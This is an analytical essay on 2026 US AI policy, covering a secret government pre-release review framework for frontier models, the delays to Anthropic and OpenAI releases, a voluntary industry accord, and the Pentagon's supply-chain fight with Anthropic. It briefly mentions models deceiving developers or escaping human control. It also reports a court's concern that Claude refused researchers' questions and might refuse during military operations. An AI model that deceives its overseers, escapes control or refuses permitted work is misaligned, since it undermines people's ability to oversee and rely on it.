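The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. A partner might be a bank or an electricity company, which could use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses before criminals had the same tool.

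The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. If the partners had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days in total.

Trump also included a clause saying that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of new models. According to Just Security, he had little choice, because a president can't create a licensing system unless a law allows it, and the order doesn't cite one.

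The order's stated purpose is cybersecurity and national security, and it doesn't mention extinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting computer systems from attack. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses or deceiving its developers might therefore not count as covered. The review also depends on a planned release, so it could easily miss a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

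The purpose also limits what we can learn from the case about existential risk. Officials didn't ask anyone to give up freedom to save humanity. A cybersecurity delay also has a natural end, because there is less reason to hold a model back once the partners have repaired their software. If officials feared that a model might escape human control, the delay would have no such end.

### Two models held back

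On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because a company that sells a model online can't easily check every customer's nationality. Access was suspended for nineteen days according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), or eighteen according to other accounts.

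Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day but had limited the launch at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

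In both cases, officials intervened before the framework was finished, and they hadn't published any standard that the models had failed to meet. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed to the delay because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the center offers no evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

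### The framework nobody outside may read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump's order made the tests and the threshold secret but not the framework, so many people expected to see it. An official told Axios that the government doesn't broadcast everything unclassified. The next day, three sources said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

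Some details of the review framework have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open models is a large gap, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right had called for publication of the framework. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the White House still hadn't released it. It remained unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

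Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, asked for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

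The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which withheld all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of them:

| Record | Length | Date | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 pages | 31 July | National security, internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order | 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
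| 28 messages to AI companies about approved partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, business confidentiality |

The earliest message in the list about partners is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, and over a month before the framework was complete, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government also cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, although a president's order can't by itself create a power that Congress hasn't granted.

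The national-security reason seems at odds with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. A judge could ask to see the seven pages and decide whether any are safe to release, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

The government has also published less about its own testing. In June, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, to pause public reports on the models it reviews (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal). More recently, officials asked the unit, since renamed, to report informally to the White House, two former officials said in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics fear that the White House could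 soften the unit's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the tests and the list of trusted partners secret. If the test questions were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any less dangerous. Some questions might also reveal flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose which companies to break into for a copy of an unreleased model or access to one.

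Defenders can add that the review is voluntary and the two known delays were short. The Congressional Research Service thinks early access may help agencies find weaknesses and possible misuse before a model is released. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant who criticizes the framework, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle.

She objects that officials have kept much more than the tests secret. She compares the review to export controls, for which the US government has for decades published thresholds while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For encryption, the threshold was key length, so a software company could look up the permitted length and know whether it needed a licence, without learning anything about how American spies broke codes.

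The comparison is imperfect, because a company chooses the length of a key but can't know how well a model hacks until it has trained and tested it. De Mooy suggests a public screen, such as the amount of computation used in training or a list of worrying abilities, followed by secret tests for models flagged by the screen. She acknowledges that officials would have to update a computation limit as training methods improved. But a developer well below the limit would know that it was unlikely to face a review.

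De Mooy proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer about any such review. Little is known about most of them:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The NSA director decides. The threshold is classified, and the leaked definition is vague. |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get the model. The order doesn't cover what happens if officials want longer. |
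| Who gets early access, and why? | About 100 organisations had it by August. Officials have published neither the names nor the criteria. |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | The order provides no appeal and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. |
| What will the public learn? | The order doesn't require officials to publish anything. |

The order doesn't require reports to Congress either. A yearly report could give the number of models reviewed and the length and result of each review without revealing anything about the tests. Legislators could then see whether reviews were getting longer or whether one company always waited longest.

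### A licence in all but name

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, calls the review a "de facto gating mechanism" that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. The government would be very unlikely to win a court case defending a licensing system that Congress never approved, but it doesn't need such a system if companies do what it asks. A company that voluntarily delays a launch has no official decision to appeal. If the company refuses, officials may use a different law against it, as they did with Anthropic.

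In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out. The 28 withheld messages may contain nothing worse than the names of banks and software firms, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check.

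Secrecy also favours the companies that know the rules. Stan reports that the large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell its investors whether its next model might be delayed for a month. Fortune (2026) reported complaints from smaller AI laboratories. Their disadvantage may be modest for now, because few of them build models near the frontier and the framework reportedly excludes open models.

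People who worry about extinction complain instead that the review may check for the wrong things. According to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, the leaked parts don't seem to address many core AI safety concerns. If so, the public has accepted the secrecy without getting much protection from the dangers that are supposed to justify drastic measures.

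### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the White House tried a more public approach. On the 29th, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of checks:

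1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor who tests the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that reads the audits and makes the company act on them.

The accord covers more of the dangers that worry safety researchers than the June order does, because it includes training and the misbehaviour of the models themselves. But it is much weaker, because it has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". It is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the newspaper that it was "no substitute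 for hard law".

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would each hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The public can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will learn little about safety unless the companies or the government publish the auditors' findings.

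On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, so the report would be due around 1 February 2027. The group is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Holding companies liable in open court would be less secretive than approving their models in private, but courts usually do so only after somebody has been harmed.

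### Whether the overseer wants the capability too

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has a conflict of interest in the review of dangerous models because it also wants to use them. Through the NSA, which is part of the department, it decides which models need a review and may see them before anyone else. Three days after signing the June order, Trump issued a memorandum telling the security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

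The Defense Department had already quarrelled with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using the model for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and Anthropic refused the day before. On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a company's products out of its systems and its contractors' work.

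Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the results. On 27 August a federal court in California found that the designation under one of them was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Claude had refused to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during a real operation and that people might die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority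 Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also thought the law didn't require the supplier to have hostile motives, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The Washington judges concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

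On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national-security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The court still hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant one. In the meantime, the second designation remains in force.

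The Pentagon insisted on keeping an option that its supplier considered dangerous, and punished the supplier for refusing to allow it. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon planned to use AI to watch Americans, since a military buyer may reasonably refuse to let a supplier veto lawful operations. But a limit to lawful uses protects Americans less than it seems to. Section 702, for example, let the FBI search for Americans' messages without a warrant, and an AI model could read and sort far more of them than human agents could.

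This makes the secret framework's limits on government use particularly important. Trump's order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government may use the models it receives for review, and these could stop the NSA from trying out an unreleased model on its own surveillance work. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done so, but outsiders can't read the limits or find out whether anyone enforces them.

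The lawsuit has also shown how a company's warnings about AI can be used against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to side with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Anthropic's opponents used warnings that the company had given as reasons for caution to argue for more state power over it.

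### How far this is from lock-in

The review gives a few officials broad discretion without published rules, but it is far from authoritarian lock-in. Both companies released their models within three weeks. A court ruled against the Defense Department on one of the designations, journalists obtained parts of the framework, and a nonprofit could sue for the rest. Voters can replace the president who created the arrangement, and Congress could pass a law to supersede it.

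Events so far only partly support Leicht's forecast that government control will tighten after every scare. Officials intervened quickly after Mythos and have kept the power to do so again. But after the summer's hacking incidents, when fear of AI was much greater, the White House chose a voluntary accord with no penalties. Leicht might answer that the secret review still continued, and that half a year is too short to test a forecast about gradual change.

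Secrecy may make the review look milder than it is. The public knows about the delays to Fable and GPT-5.6 because Fable was already on sale and OpenAI announced the restriction on GPT-5.6. If officials had quietly persuaded a third company to postpone an unannounced model, or to change the model's answers about politics, the public might not know.
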